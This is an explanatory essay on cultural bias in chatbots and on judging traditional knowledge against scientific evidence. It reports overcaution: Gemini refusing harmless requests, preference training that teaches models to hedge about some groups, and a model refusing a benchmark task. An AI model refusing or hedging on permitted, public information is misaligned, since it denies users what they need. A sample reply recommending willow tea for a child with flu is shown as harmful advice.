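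The figure was even higher for White people, at 23 of 24. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans rarely mention their race, so text that does mention it often comes from others. If they are right, the problem stems from who writes about a group, and it can affect a dominant group too. The results were weaker for many other identities, and the effect disappeared on tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive. Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought answers closer to what Black participants wrote, though not in every model.

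Readers still notice an outsider's voice in newer stories. In *TALES* (2025), Indian participants complained that AI-written stories relied on markers that foreigners associate with India. One said, "I would say the writer is not from India." Another story included Kashi Yatra, a wedding ritual in which the groom pretends to renounce the world, and a participant objected that it was not part of their culture. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) collected reactions from five African communities. Some stories included a Kikuyu name among details from other cultures, which made the name feel "thrown in". Others had almost no local detail, and an AmaXhosa participant called one "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". If a developer responds to that complaint by requiring more cultural terms, the stories will contain more thrown-in names.

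### Flattening

A model can describe a group accurately and still leave out most of its members. Wang and colleagues also measured how varied the answers were. On every question, all four models' answers varied less than the human participants' answers on nearly every measure. In 100 answers on a five-point scale, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the points. When models wrote as nonbinary people, the text often included complaints that others ignore their pronouns, while one human participant explained that they use both "he" and "they".

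Making GPT-4's word choice more random reduced the flatness but did not remove it. At a randomness setting of 1.4 (the default is 1), GPT-4 matched people only in its share of unusual words, and it did so because it had begun to write nonsense.

Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which rewards a model for producing likely text. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model predicts best by matching the real proportions. If 70% of a group writes one thing and 30% another, the ideal model gives the two answers in the same ratio. Preference training can turn such a majority into near unanimity, as with the raters of the Manhattan answers. But one of the four models had no alignment training, and its answers were flat too.

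Flattening also occurs in more recent models. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the profiles of 1,000 real respondents to the World Values Survey, with details such as age, education, occupation and continent. The models answered 55 survey questions as each person. The researchers counted how often a model's answers were closer to the typical answers of the person's group than the person's own answers were. A randomly chosen member of the group would be closer about half the time. GPT-5.1 was closer 81% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B 83%. Yet the profiles made five of the seven models more accurate on average.

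This measure can't show that the models were prejudiced. If all you know about a person is that they are a 45-year-old teacher in Africa, it is also reasonable to guess the typical answer, and a model that always did so would score close to 100%. The harm comes when a product treats that guess as the user's own view.

Zhong and colleagues recommend giving a model the user's past conversations instead of a profile. With simulated conversations about careers and investments, GPT-5.1's rate fell from 81% to 32%. But the correlation between its answers and the person's real ones also fell, from 0.61 with the profile to 0.54 with the career conversations and 0.57 with the investment ones. It was 0.58 with no information about the person. So GPT-5.1's answers moved away from the group without moving closer to the individual. If a recommendation depends on a user's values, asking the user is safer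 than inferring them from a profile or past conversations.

### Gemini's pictures of people

The best-known case of misplaced diversity is Google's Gemini chatbot. When people asked it for pictures of historical figures in February 2024, it produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused to draw white people, according to Gizmodo (2024). Google paused Gemini's pictures of people on 22 February, about three weeks after launching the feature.

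The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, since a user who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also over-corrected by becoming much more cautious than Google intended and refusing some harmless requests.

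Google restored Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people later in 2024 with a new image model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users and only in English. Google's *New in Gemini* credits technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. It does not explain how the system decides when to show a range of people.

A separate image model drew the pictures, so the episode is weak evidence of how often chatbots make such mistakes in writing, though the same design error could occur there. Like OpenAI's secret additions to DALL-E 2 prompts, Google's tuning countered a real bias but did not adequately distinguish when it should apply from when it shouldn't.

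### When groups should get different answers

Text models can also ignore differences that matter. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) report in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that Gemini recommended the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. They define *difference awareness* as a model's ability to treat groups differently, and tested whether models do so when they should. Of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks, 32 were based on treating every group the same.

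Their eight tests contain 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between groups. For example, a model must say whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. In the other half, the groups should get the same treatment. The researchers calculated two scores:

DiffAware = A / (all questions where the groups differ)

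CtxtAware = A / (A + F),

where A is the number of differences the model identifies correctly, and F is the number of times it singles out a group when it should treat both alike. If a model gets 600 of the 1,000 difference questions right and wrongly singles out a group on 200 of the others, its DiffAware score is 0.6 and its CtxtAware score is 600/800, or 0.75.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two standard fairness benchmarks, including BBQ, but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

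The researchers then gave three of the larger models four common debiasing prompts, such as a request to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes. DiffAware fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, meaning that the models also reported differences where there were none.

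This does not show that debiasing erased knowledge from the models. One of the prompts described taking any protected characteristic into account as illegal, so a model that ignored group differences was following instructions. But developers do use such prompts, and the models applied the instruction even where it made no sense. The tests are also largely American, and half of them depend on value judgements. A model loses points, for example, if its answer opposes extra efforts to recruit Black managers, which is a political view that many people hold.

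### Refusing and hedging

Preference training can teach a model to avoid a subject if raters penalise offensive answers much more than unhelpful ones. Suppose a helpful answer earns 1 point, an offensive one loses 10, and a vague one earns 0.6. If a direct answer about French customs has a 1% chance of offending a rater, its expected score is 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89, which is higher than the vague answer's score. If a direct answer about Lenape customs has a 5% chance, its expected score is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, which is lower. Training on these scores would teach the model to answer questions about the French and hedge about the Lenape, even if every rater meant to protect the Lenape.

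A model is sometimes right to decline, as when a community keeps a ceremony private or when GPT-4o would not guess where a Turkish speaker lives. Declining is a failure when the information is public and the user needs it. If a pupil gets three paragraphs on Dutch motives but only a warning about sensitivity on Lenape motives, the answer still omits the Lenape side, which is the problem the correction was supposed to fix.

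A test can easily miss this failure, because a vague answer contains no false claim or slur. In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to assess mistaken statements about social norms and counted evasive answers as a separate category. They left one model out of the comparison of overall harmful-answer rates because it refused the task so systematically, which might otherwise have made it look safe.

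### Minorities within minorities

A correction can avoid all four failures and still harm people if it repeats only what a culture's most powerful members say about that culture. Political theorists use the phrase *minorities within minorities* for the people this leaves out, such as dissenters, lower castes and, despite their numbers, women. If a developer added the Indian defence of widow-burning to a model that had learned only the British account, the model would have a Western and a non-Western view but nothing from the widows themselves.

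Ordinary training methods favour the dominant account because people with schooling and status write more of the training text and are easier for developers to recruit as raters. In BehanBox's *The Biases And Blinkers Of Big Tech’s Language Models*, Aindriya Barua, who built a tool for detecting hate speech in Indian languages, warns that if one caste is overrepresented in the data, "the model will learn that".

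Barua gives an example from recent debates about a beef ban in West Bengal. The ban hurt Muslims and also very poor Dalits, people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, who depended on selling cattle. If a chatbot explained the ban by saying that Hindus revere cows, its answer would be respectful and non-Western but would leave these Dalits out. Barua was describing comments on social media, not chatbot answers, so the example doesn't show whether chatbots have this problem, but it is a reason to test for it.

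Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, come closer to measuring it. They had models choose between a local norm and a person's conflicting preference. In one situation, a woman visiting a home in Afghanistan would rather wear a loose scarf than cover her hair fully. The models sided with the norm more often in Asian and Middle Eastern settings than in Western and Latin American ones. On average, they also allowed the least freedom to people acting in their own country. An Afghan woman who dislikes the rule might therefore get less support than an American visitor.

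Most of the models in the main comparison were small, and a forced choice leaves no room for compromise. The researchers also put similar questions to people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants disagreed with each other most when judging situations in their own country. So outsiders can easily mistake a disputed rule for a settled one, and a model trained on their accounts would probably make the same mistake.

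Models can also go wrong by treating universal rights as local customs. Liang and colleagues divided 3,323 norms into universal ones, such as the ban on torture, and culture-specific ones, such as not standing chopsticks upright in rice. When a statement presented a universal norm as specific to one culture, the models' answers counted as harmful 44% to 87% of the time, usually because the models accepted the claim. The range was 2% to 17% when a statement presented a local custom as binding on everyone. Llama models that had correctly labelled nearly every universal norm still failed on more than 70% of the statements that presented one as local.

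Some of these failures may be less serious than the label makes them sound. "Torture is unacceptable in Norwegian culture" is true, even though it leaves out everyone else. GPT-5.5 wrote the statements and judged the answers, although two other judges ranked the models in nearly the same order. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that people dispute where universal norms end. The imbalance still matters, because a woman who asks whether her family may force her to marry needs to hear about her rights as well as her family's customs.

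### Strategic essentialism

Caricature and flattening both rest on *essentialism*, the view that all members of a culture share fixed traits. Marginalised groups sometimes simplify themselves in this way on purpose to win something such as equal rights, a tactic Spivak named *strategic essentialism* in the 1980s. For example, a people claiming land in court may say "we have always held this land in common" while its members still argue about what that means.

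Critics object that strategic essentialism rests on a false idea of the group and can harden into dogma. The group's most powerful members often write the simplified version, and others may suffer for questioning it. Nationalists can use the same language to declare who truly belongs. Spivak disowned the term in 2008 because nationalists had used it to promote essentialism that was not strategic.

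These objections are stronger when a chatbot repeats the simplified version. A movement can drop a slogan once it has won or when its members object, but a model goes on repeating it to people who don't know that it began as a tactic. Refusing to repeat it, however, might weaken a land claim by people with little other leverage. It is usually best to attribute the claim, as in "The tribal council states that the people have always held the land in common." If there is evidence that members disagree, the model should mention it. Attribution presents the group's case without implying that it describes every member.

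### A paired test

A developer can tell a correction from an over-correction by writing pairs of requests that differ only in whether culture is relevant. For example, a user writes, "I'm Lenape. Write two sentences for my class about who lived on Manhattan in 1600." The second request is identical but asks how many people live there now. The first answer should mention the Lenape, and the second should be the same one any other user would get. A pair that tests for misplaced diversity could ask for descriptions of six nurses in London today and six directors of the Dutch West India Company in 1626.

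Suppose the developer writes 100 pairs and compares the original model with two possible fixes.

| Version | Uses culture correctly when relevant | Brings in culture when irrelevant | CtxtAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Fix A | 70 | 8 | 0.90 |
| Fix B | 75 | 60 | 0.56 |

The paired requests show that Fix B brings up culture most of the time, whether or not it matters. A test with only the culturally relevant requests would therefore favour Fix B. Fix A is a real improvement, with the small drawback that it brings up culture needlessly more often than the original did. The CtxtAware score alone would hide this drawback because it still rises slightly, so the developer should also report the plain counts.

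The developer should count refusals separately, because a model that refuses everything never brings in culture needlessly and so would get a perfect score in the third column. The developer should also ask the same question many times, and include questions on which the group is known to disagree, because flattening can't be detected from a single answer. The categories in *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models find cultural errors, could help with scoring. One category covers both applying a trait to a whole population and merging regional customs into one, and another covers leaving out necessary context.

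Another check is to change the cultural cue while keeping the question the same. Miao and colleagues wrote each conversation in three versions: one with neutral details, one with details typical of a country, and one with those details plus a statement such as "I am from France". If the answer to an arithmetic question changes between versions, the model is adapting to something it should ignore. The language of the request should vary too. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) reports that models tailor answers to a stereotypical country for each language, so a question in Spanish may get an answer tailored to Mexico.

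The hardest part is deciding when culture is relevant, and people within a culture will disagree about that. An elder may think custom should settle whether a widow can remarry, while the widow may only want to know the law. The developer should have women, lower castes and religious dissenters label the requests separately from community leaders, and leave any requests the groups disagree on out of both halves. A good answer to one of those requests, such as the widow's, would explain the custom, the law and the dispute, and let her decide.

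## When traditional knowledge and scientific evidence disagree

A chatbot can leave a widow to decide whether to remarry, but if she asks whether a traditional tea will bring down her fever, she needs to know whether it works. The chatbot can recognise her culture as a source of knowledge, but giving that culture's claims more credit than the evidence supports could put her at risk.

### Separating the claims

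Most traditions combine several kinds of claim. In *The periodical Science touts Indigenous science* (2024), the American biologist Jerry Coyne complains that mātauranga Māori, the Māori body of knowledge, mixes practical matters, such as when to collect eels or berries, with morality, religion and a life force called *mauri*. Coyne thinks this mixture keeps it from being science. The mixture also gives a chatbot a reason to answer each part differently.

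The claim that willow bark lowers a fever is *empirical*. Evidence can count for or against it, and a model should report that evidence the same way for a Lakota remedy as for a Swiss one. Knowing which morning is dry enough to burn undergrowth but damp enough to keep the fire small is a *practical skill*. People show this skill by choosing the right morning, often without any written theory, so a model usually does best to describe what they do and refer the user to them.

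*Values* are a different case. In *Standing for Unči Maka (Grandmother Earth) and All Life* (2023), American Horse, Afraid of Bear-Cook and colleagues, a group of Lakota elders and scholars, describe asking how an innovation would affect all life for seven generations before deciding to use it. Experiments could inform that decision but could not refute the rule of considering seven generations.

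Some traditional knowledge is *cosmological belief*. *An Urgent Message on Artificial Intelligence from the Kogui People* (Campbell, 2026) is a statement drawn from the words of Mamo Vangelio Moscote Alberto and Saka Rosa Mamatacán Sauna, who live in the mountains of northern Colombia. They explain that everything exists first in a living thought called Aluna. A model can explain this belief and attribute it to the Kogui, and there is no experimental evidence to report. But the statement also suggests that science might describe Aluna as the quantum vacuum. If a user asks about this comparison with physics, the model should say that physicists use the term for the lowest-energy state of physical fields, and that as far as anyone knows, this state does not think.

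One statement can contain more than one kind of claim. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the Blackfoot word for "bee", *naamóó*, refers to how a bee's sound changes as it flies toward you and away again. The witness called this a "relational Doppler effect" and said it showed a deep understanding of frequencies and "quantum". If the etymology is right, the word records a careful observation, but not the law that relates the change in pitch to the bee's speed, or any quantum theory. A model should assess these claims separately so that it can acknowledge the observation without misleading the user about physics.

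Sorting claims this way can override people's own understanding of them. American Horse and colleagues write that the Lakota traditionally have no concept of religion in the Western sense. They describe other realms of existence as part of physics, and the presence of these realms as "measurable, visible, and replicable". A chatbot that files this under "Lakota religious beliefs" or calls it a metaphor replaces their account with another. It should report that they regard these realms as physically real and part of their science, and that mainstream physicists have not detected them.

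### Running Horse Collin and Coyne

This dispute has recently extended to AI. Yvette Running Horse Collin, a contributor to *Standing for Unči Maka*, directs an institute for traditional sciences that Oglala Lakota elders established, according to IUCN's *Yvette Running Horse Collin*. In 2026 she argued in *Science* that developers train AI to use Western data and concepts as the "control" against which it interprets everything else, so it would judge Indigenous concepts by Western methods. She concluded that Indigenous AI is impossible within the current framework.

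She also argues that Western researchers aim to obtain and convey information, while in Indigenous science "information must come with a purpose". For the Lakota, that purpose is to preserve all life, and an answer cannot be right unless the work began with an ethical purpose and process.

American Horse and colleagues give an example of what this can achieve. The Lakota used to cook in buffalo stomach linings and bladders, which were waterproof and biodegradable but needed frequent replacement. When European traders brought metal pots, some Lakota accepted them, assuming the makers had considered the effect on everyone's health and way of life, as a Lakota inventor would have. The pots contained lead, and stomach illnesses spread. People also needed more and more animal skins to trade for pots. Testing only whether a pot could boil water would not have revealed either problem.

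Coyne replied in November 2026 in *Is indigenous science really science?*, which quotes Running Horse Collin at length. He defines knowledge as justified true belief and grants that Indigenous people have acquired plenty of it through trial and error, for example in Polynesian navigation. Willow bark led to aspirin, and the bark of the South American cinchona tree led to the malaria drug quinine. But he argues that folk observations become part of science only when somebody tests them. He applies the same rule to Europeans. English milkmaids who had caught cowpox did not catch smallpox, but the vaccine came from Edward Jenner, who tested the idea. So Coyne cannot fairly be accused of discounting a claim because of who makes it.

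He also points to remedies that failed, quoting a news report that by 2009 the US government had spent $2.5 billion over ten years testing alternative treatments. Echinacea for colds, ginkgo for memory and shark cartilage for cancer did no better than dummy pills. Ginger capsules seemed to help with nausea from chemotherapy, and acupuncture with certain conditions.

The list is weaker evidence about Indigenous medicine than Coyne suggests. Two of the failures on it are shark cartilage, which became a popular cancer remedy in the 1990s, and glucosamine, a modern supplement. Plains peoples did use echinacea, but a trial of a commercial extract is only indirect evidence about a healer's own preparation.

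Coyne's rule is also stricter than his definition. He concludes that folk knowledge "not tested with the methods of modern science" does not count as knowledge. But a navigator who had reached the same island many times had a justified true belief about how to get there, even if no scientist had checked it. Cinchona bark relieved malarial fevers in Europe for well over a century before chemists isolated quinine in 1820 (Coyne dates this to the mid-eighteenth century). *If Indigenous Peoples Stand with the Sciences* objects to recognising Indigenous knowledge only after modern science has verified it.

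A tradition's experience is worth more when people would easily have noticed a mistake. A navigator with a false belief misses the island. A healer learns much less from experience, because most fevers pass on their own. Suppose 90 in 100 people with a common fever recover within a week whatever they drink. A healer who gives all 100 a useless tea will see 90 recover and could reasonably conclude that it works.

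American Horse and colleagues describe a form of peer review in which only people of proven character with deep first-hand experience of a subject may speak on it. This is a good defence against frauds and careless observers, but it wouldn't help here because the healer is wrong despite being honest and experienced. A controlled trial would reveal the mistake because it also follows people who did not drink the tea, so Coyne has the stronger argument about fevers.

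Running Horse Collin's point about purpose still holds. A purpose can determine which questions people ask, who may publish the answers and what people do with them, but not what the answers are. The pots contained lead whatever anyone intended, though a tradition that required people to ask about health had a better chance of finding it in time.

### When local knowledge was right

Outsiders have often dismissed claims they could have checked. Berkeley Science Review's *Science and Society* (2025) gives the example of California, where Indigenous people burned the land for thousands of years to care for it, until settlers stopped them. Without these burns, brush and dead wood build up and feed larger fires.

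The history of the horse shows both what a tradition can add and where it can conflict with the evidence. Many historians believed that horses spread across the Great Plains after 1680, when Pueblo people in New Mexico drove out the Spanish and traded the horses they left behind. These historians relied on colonial records, although Europeans had not yet visited much of the Plains. Several peoples' oral histories gave an earlier date, but "oral tradition was discounted", the Comanche historian Jimmy Arterberry told *Science* (2023).

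Arterberry and Running Horse Collin worked with dozens of other researchers on *Early dispersal of domestic horses into the Great Plains and northern Rockies*, published the same year. They dated horse bones from museums and analysed their DNA and chemistry. They found that people far north of the Spanish settlements had fully adopted horses by 1650 at the latest. In Sapiens' *Scientists Uplift Indigenous Human-Horse Histories*, two of the researchers explain that one foal from Wyoming was born and died locally. This contradicted a European who wrote in 1724 that the Comanche had not yet managed to raise colts. The tradition was right on this point, though one historian told *Science* that his colleagues had been moving toward the earlier date for decades.

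The same study counted against a different tradition. The Lakota hold that they have lived with the horse "since time immemorial", and Running Horse Collin had argued in her doctoral thesis that horses never died out in the Americas. The researchers looked for DNA from the continent's ice-age horses in the remains of 29 horses from the seventeenth century onward, and in living horses that the Lakota and others keep. They found none, and the horses they tested had Spanish and, later, British ancestry.

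This is strong evidence that the horses the team sampled do not descend from a population that never left North America, but it doesn't rule out an older relationship with horses. DNA in Arctic soil suggests that some wild horses survived there until about 5,000 years ago, so a memory of them might have lasted. Not all oral traditions agree with the Lakota one. The Pawnee word for "horse" translates as "new dog", and the Pawnee archaeologist Carlton Shield Chief Gover told *Science* that his people's traditions do not claim they always had horses.

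The researchers acknowledged in their paper that they had not resolved every difference of interpretation, and they included a statement from Lakota elders. A chatbot could likewise tell a pupil that the bones confirm an early spread of horses, that the DNA points to Spanish ancestry, and that Lakota elders describe a much older bond with horses. If it said only that oral tradition was right, or only that science disproved the legend, it would leave out half of what the team found.

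### Two-eyed seeing

The horse project resembles what Mi'kmaw elders in eastern Canada call *Etuaptmumk*, or two-eyed seeing. It means seeing the strengths of Indigenous knowledge with one eye and the strengths of Western science with the other, and using both eyes together. Wisdom School's *The Practice of Etuaptmumk* (2026) describes it as holding both kinds of knowledge "without forcing one to submit to the other". In a *Nature* article, scientists proposed it for fields as sensitive as mental health. Coyne criticises that article in *Two-eyed seeing* (2025).

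Traditional knowledge and science are easiest to combine when they do different jobs. On the Pacific coast, Indigenous communities are rebuilding clam gardens, the terraced beaches with rock walls that their ancestors made. Marco Hatch, a marine ecologist and member of the Samish Indian Nation, surveys the shellfish for seven of these communities and calls himself "a glorified clam counter" in University of Arizona's *Braiding knowledge* (2026). The communities build from their ancestors' design, and his counts help them track how the clams are doing.

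In *More touting of indigenous knowledge as coequal with modern science* (2026), Coyne objects to the metaphor because it implies that modern science is half blind. In the case of the horse, researchers did miss something. Archaeologists had dated very few horse bones from the Plains because they assumed the bones were either from the ice age or from settlers' animals. The oral histories were a good reason to check. Coyne could accept this as another folk observation that led to a scientific test, so the practical disagreement is smaller than the argument over the metaphor suggests.

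The proposal to see with both eyes is less useful when traditional knowledge and scientific evidence disagree. It advises against forcing either to give way, but someone deciding whether to drink a tea for a fever has to act on one answer. Kimmerer and Artelle (2024), in *Time to support Indigenous science*, call for a climate that "values pluralism while protecting sovereignty". That is good advice about who controls knowledge and whom institutions support, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two incompatible medical claims.

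### Are all ways of knowing equally valid?

One response to such disagreements is that no one has to choose between the two accounts. *Decolonizing Science* describes other ways of knowing as "equally legitimate" to Western science. The American philosopher Paul Boghossian argued against a view of this kind, which he called *equal validity*, in his book *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). He began with a dispute over where the first Americans came from. Archaeologists held that they came from Asia, while some Lakota held that their ancestors came from inside the earth. An archaeologist who worked with the Zuni had told a newspaper that their view of prehistory was just as valid as the archaeological one. Boghossian replied that the two accounts cannot both be true, because if the first Americans came from Asia, they did not come from inside the earth.

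A relativist can answer that each belief is justified by the standards of its own community, and that no further standard exists. Boghossian asked what justifies that claim. If the justification holds for everyone, at least one standard is not relative to a community. If it holds only by the relativist's own standards, nobody else has a reason to accept it. He also argued that if separate standards prevent the powerful from criticising the beliefs of the oppressed, they prevent the oppressed from criticising the beliefs of the powerful too. The Lakota would then have no grounds for calling the colonial account of them false, as American Horse and colleagues do.

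The philosopher Martin Kusch, who defends relativism, replies that relativists need only deny that there is a neutral position from which to rank standards; they need not believe all standards are equally good. A Lakota elder and a geneticist can each give reasons for preferring their own standards, but neither can prove the case without relying on standards the other may reject. This view is more plausible than equal validity, and it is a useful warning to developers who think a chatbot can judge every tradition neutrally.

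Most questions that people ask a chatbot don't require choosing between traditional knowledge and scientific evidence. A grandmother and a paediatrician may explain a child's illness differently, but both want the child's temperature to fall and both can read a thermometer, so they share a standard for whether it has. The disagreement is deeper over claims such as the Lakota account of other realms, where American Horse and colleagues hold that the trained human body, mind and spirit are the measuring instrument. An outsider can't repeat the measurement without years of training, and a sceptic will doubt that this training leaves a person able to notice an error. A model can explain this impasse without claiming to resolve it.

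### What developers tell their models

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to give balanced information on genuinely contested questions but to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. They consider it a failure of honesty to be deliberately vague to avoid controversy. They also allow Claude to explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it, and want it to be wary of reducing the world's diversity. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the hope that people of many ethical traditions would find Claude "open-minded, and culturally savvy".

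OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company calls its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* lists "Seek the truth together" as one of the document's headings. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the 2025 version says that a model should by default take an objective point of view, present perspectives from across a range of opinion on request, and give information without regulated advice, such as medical advice. The Model Spec also forbids steering users by emphasising or leaving out important perspectives, as Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports.

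These rules would permit a good answer about a traditional remedy, but the model must still make the difficult judgement of whether a question is contested before it can choose between balancing views and speaking plainly. If it classifies every traditional remedy as contested, it will present a healer's view and a conclusive trial as two opinions, but if it classifies none that way, it will present a lack of research as proof that a remedy fails. A model that leaves out the healer's view altogether might never detect the omission.

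Tests of medical knowledge don't necessarily reveal these mistakes. For example, researchers have tested language models on China's licensing exam for traditional medicine. A high score shows that a model knows which herbs a trained practitioner would prescribe, but a user with a fever also needs to know whether the herbs work and whether they are safe to take with her other medicines.

### A remedy for fever

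Suppose a user writes, "My Lakota grandmother gives us willow bark tea for a fever. Does it work? My son is six and has the flu."

A dismissive model might reply, "There is no scientific evidence for folk remedies. Please see a doctor." The first sentence is false, since willow bark contains salicin, which the body turns into a close relative of aspirin. The reply is also unsafe because it omits the fact the mother most needs, and because she has probably seen the tea help someone and has little reason to listen to a model that seems unaware of that.

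A model that endorses the remedy might reply, "Your grandmother's wisdom goes back thousands of years, and willow is nature's aspirin. A cup every few hours should help him." This advice could do serious harm, even though it sounds respectful and even scientific. In children with flu, aspirin raises the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the liver and brain, so the tea's resemblance to aspirin is the reason not to give it to him.

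A better answer would be:

"I'd advise against giving it to your son. Willow bark contains a substance related to aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness called Reye's syndrome in children with flu. Your grandmother has good reason to use it with adults, because it can ease pain and may lower a fever, though researchers have tested it mainly for back pain and the strength of a tea varies. In *Standing for Unči Maka*, Lakota elders write that all forms of life have medicine. Your grandmother can tell you what that means for how your family gathers the bark. Paracetamol, at the dose on the label for his age and weight, is a safer choice. He needs medical help at once if he is confused, hard to wake, struggling to breathe or vomiting repeatedly."

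The answer gives the warning first because the child is ill now. It attributes the tea to the grandmother and only the general principle to the elders, who do not discuss willow tea in that passage. Corrections for cultural bias tend to produce caricature and hedging, but this answer doesn't invent a ceremony to sound more Lakota or retreat into advice to respect all traditions.

For a healthy adult, the answer could include much more about the practice and would need different warnings, such as those about aspirin allergies, stomach ulcers, pregnancy and blood-thinning drugs. If the mother had asked what to say to the tree before cutting the bark, no trial would be relevant and her grandmother would be the right person to ask.

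Many traditional remedies have never been through a trial, often because few companies will pay to test a common plant that nobody can patent. A model should then say that the remedy is untested, without implying that it doesn't work, and explain what is known about its ingredients. It should also ask what treatment the user would give up, because drinking a harmless tea alongside ordinary treatment carries little risk, but drinking it instead of treatment for malaria can kill.

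Malaria also shows that a tradition can be right about a plant even when the traditional preparation is a poor choice today. In the early 1970s the Chinese chemist Tu Youyou was looking for a malaria drug and found a fourth-century recipe for treating fevers with sweet wormwood. The recipe called for soaking the plant in water and wringing out the juice, which suggested to her that heat was destroying the active ingredient. She extracted it at a low temperature, and drugs based on that ingredient, artemisinin, are now the standard treatment. But the World Health Organization advises against treating malaria with the plant itself, because the dose is unreliable and often too low to cure the patient. A chatbot trained only to respect the tradition might recommend wormwood tea for malaria, and if it were trained only to distrust the tradition, it would miss the recipe's role in the discovery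 of the drug.

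## Is cultural harm a data problem or a framing problem?

A chatbot's answer about sweet wormwood could misrepresent Chinese medicine for several reasons. The training data may not have contained the fourth-century recipe. The model may have learned the recipe but not used it, because the user asked in English. Its developers may have checked only whether it could name the plant. Or the answer may treat the recipe only as an early step toward a modern drug. Researchers disagree about which reason matters most, and each suggests a different remedy.

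### Missing or unused knowledge

On the *missing-data view*, a model can learn about a people only from its training data, and for many peoples those data contain very little. The remedy is therefore more text, ideally by the people themselves. McKenna and Tshuma explained the absence of African theory from chatbots' answers this way, and the subtitle of *The Culture Funnel* expresses a similar idea. Both premises are sound, except that some models can also search the web. But the premises don't show that missing text explains any particular failure, since a model can also fail on a subject that its data cover well.

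The *retrieval view* starts from cases where a model gets a question wrong but answers correctly once the prompt names the place, as Veselovsky and colleagues sometimes found. A model is unlikely to do this consistently unless it has already learned the answer. If most failures are of this kind, developers need to supply context, and more data would change little. It's unclear whether most are, because the tests covered countries with plenty of text, such as Turkey and France.

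Someone can hold either view and still think of cultural knowledge as a stock of facts and norms that a model has or lacks.

### Culture as a list of facts

Three researchers in Singapore reject that picture. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, hold what can be called the *definition view*, that developers go wrong when they decide what culture is. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

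1. What people say and do gets its meaning from the situation and from the relationships between those involved.
2. Developers define a culture by stand-ins such as nationality, language or survey answers, and collect facts under each heading.
3. A test built from those facts measures only how closely an answer resembles the list.
4. A developer can therefore add data and raise the score without making the answers more meaningful to people from that culture.

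Their examples of cultural facts include the location of the Merlion, a statue in Singapore that is half lion and half fish, and the claim that Singaporeans value being on time. A chatbot could state both and still be no help to a new employee in Singapore who needs to correct an older colleague without embarrassing him.

Orlowski and colleagues want models to produce "thick outputs", a term they base on Geertz's thick description. This has three necessary conditions. The model must represent a particular cultural context, which developers have deliberately kept narrow. It must be able to write about it with some nuance. And its answer must respond to the cues in the user's prompt. On this account, only a model's part in a particular exchange can be culturally aligned, not the model as a whole, so a general benchmark measures the wrong thing.

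These conditions overlap considerably with the other views, because a model can't represent a context it has no data on, and a model that ignores the cues in a prompt has a retrieval problem. Orlowski and colleagues add that data and context are not enough if nobody has said what a good answer would look like. They argue that whatever patterns the model finds in the data then end up defining cultural alignment.

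They give one weak reason for doubting the current approach, which is that it is hard to see how a machine could learn a culture's rules from text when people can't spell out those rules themselves. Few English speakers can state the rule that makes "big red bus" sound right and "red big bus" wrong, but language models follow it without trouble. A better argument is that much of a culture never gets into the text. For example, a transcript of a meeting doesn't record who waited for whom to sit down. They report no experiment, so the size of the problem is unknown.

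In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) extends the criticism from how developers describe culture to how they train models. She identifies three assumptions that larger datasets do not address: that developers can infer people's values from behaviour and express them as numbers, that these numbers capture what matters, and that a precisely defined value makes a good training target.

She uses Geertz's account of cockfighting in Bali to argue against the first assumption. Two owners may bet at even odds although one bird is plainly weaker, and a man may stake a large part of his annual income this way. Software that inferred values from the bets would rate the man a poor judge of birds. Geertz concluded that he was showing loyalty to his allies and saving face. Records of a thousand more bets would only strengthen the software's mistaken inference.

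Her example for the second assumption is German forestry. In the eighteenth century, foresters began planting timber trees at regular intervals and clearing the undergrowth, which made the wood easy to count and at first raised production. The soil then degraded, and storms and disease did more damage, but nobody noticed for generations because the foresters measured only timber. A developer who measures only quiz scores could similarly miss a loss the quiz doesn't cover.

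She is less convincing on the third assumption. She argues that optimisation pushes toward a maximum, whereas a virtue such as courage has a right amount. But a score can peak at a moderate amount. If *x* is the number of polite phrases in a letter and the score is −(*x* − 3)², the highest-scoring letter has exactly three, and training toward that score won't overshoot. Problems arise when the right number depends on the reader and the score ignores that, or when the score is only a proxy for something else that people care about.

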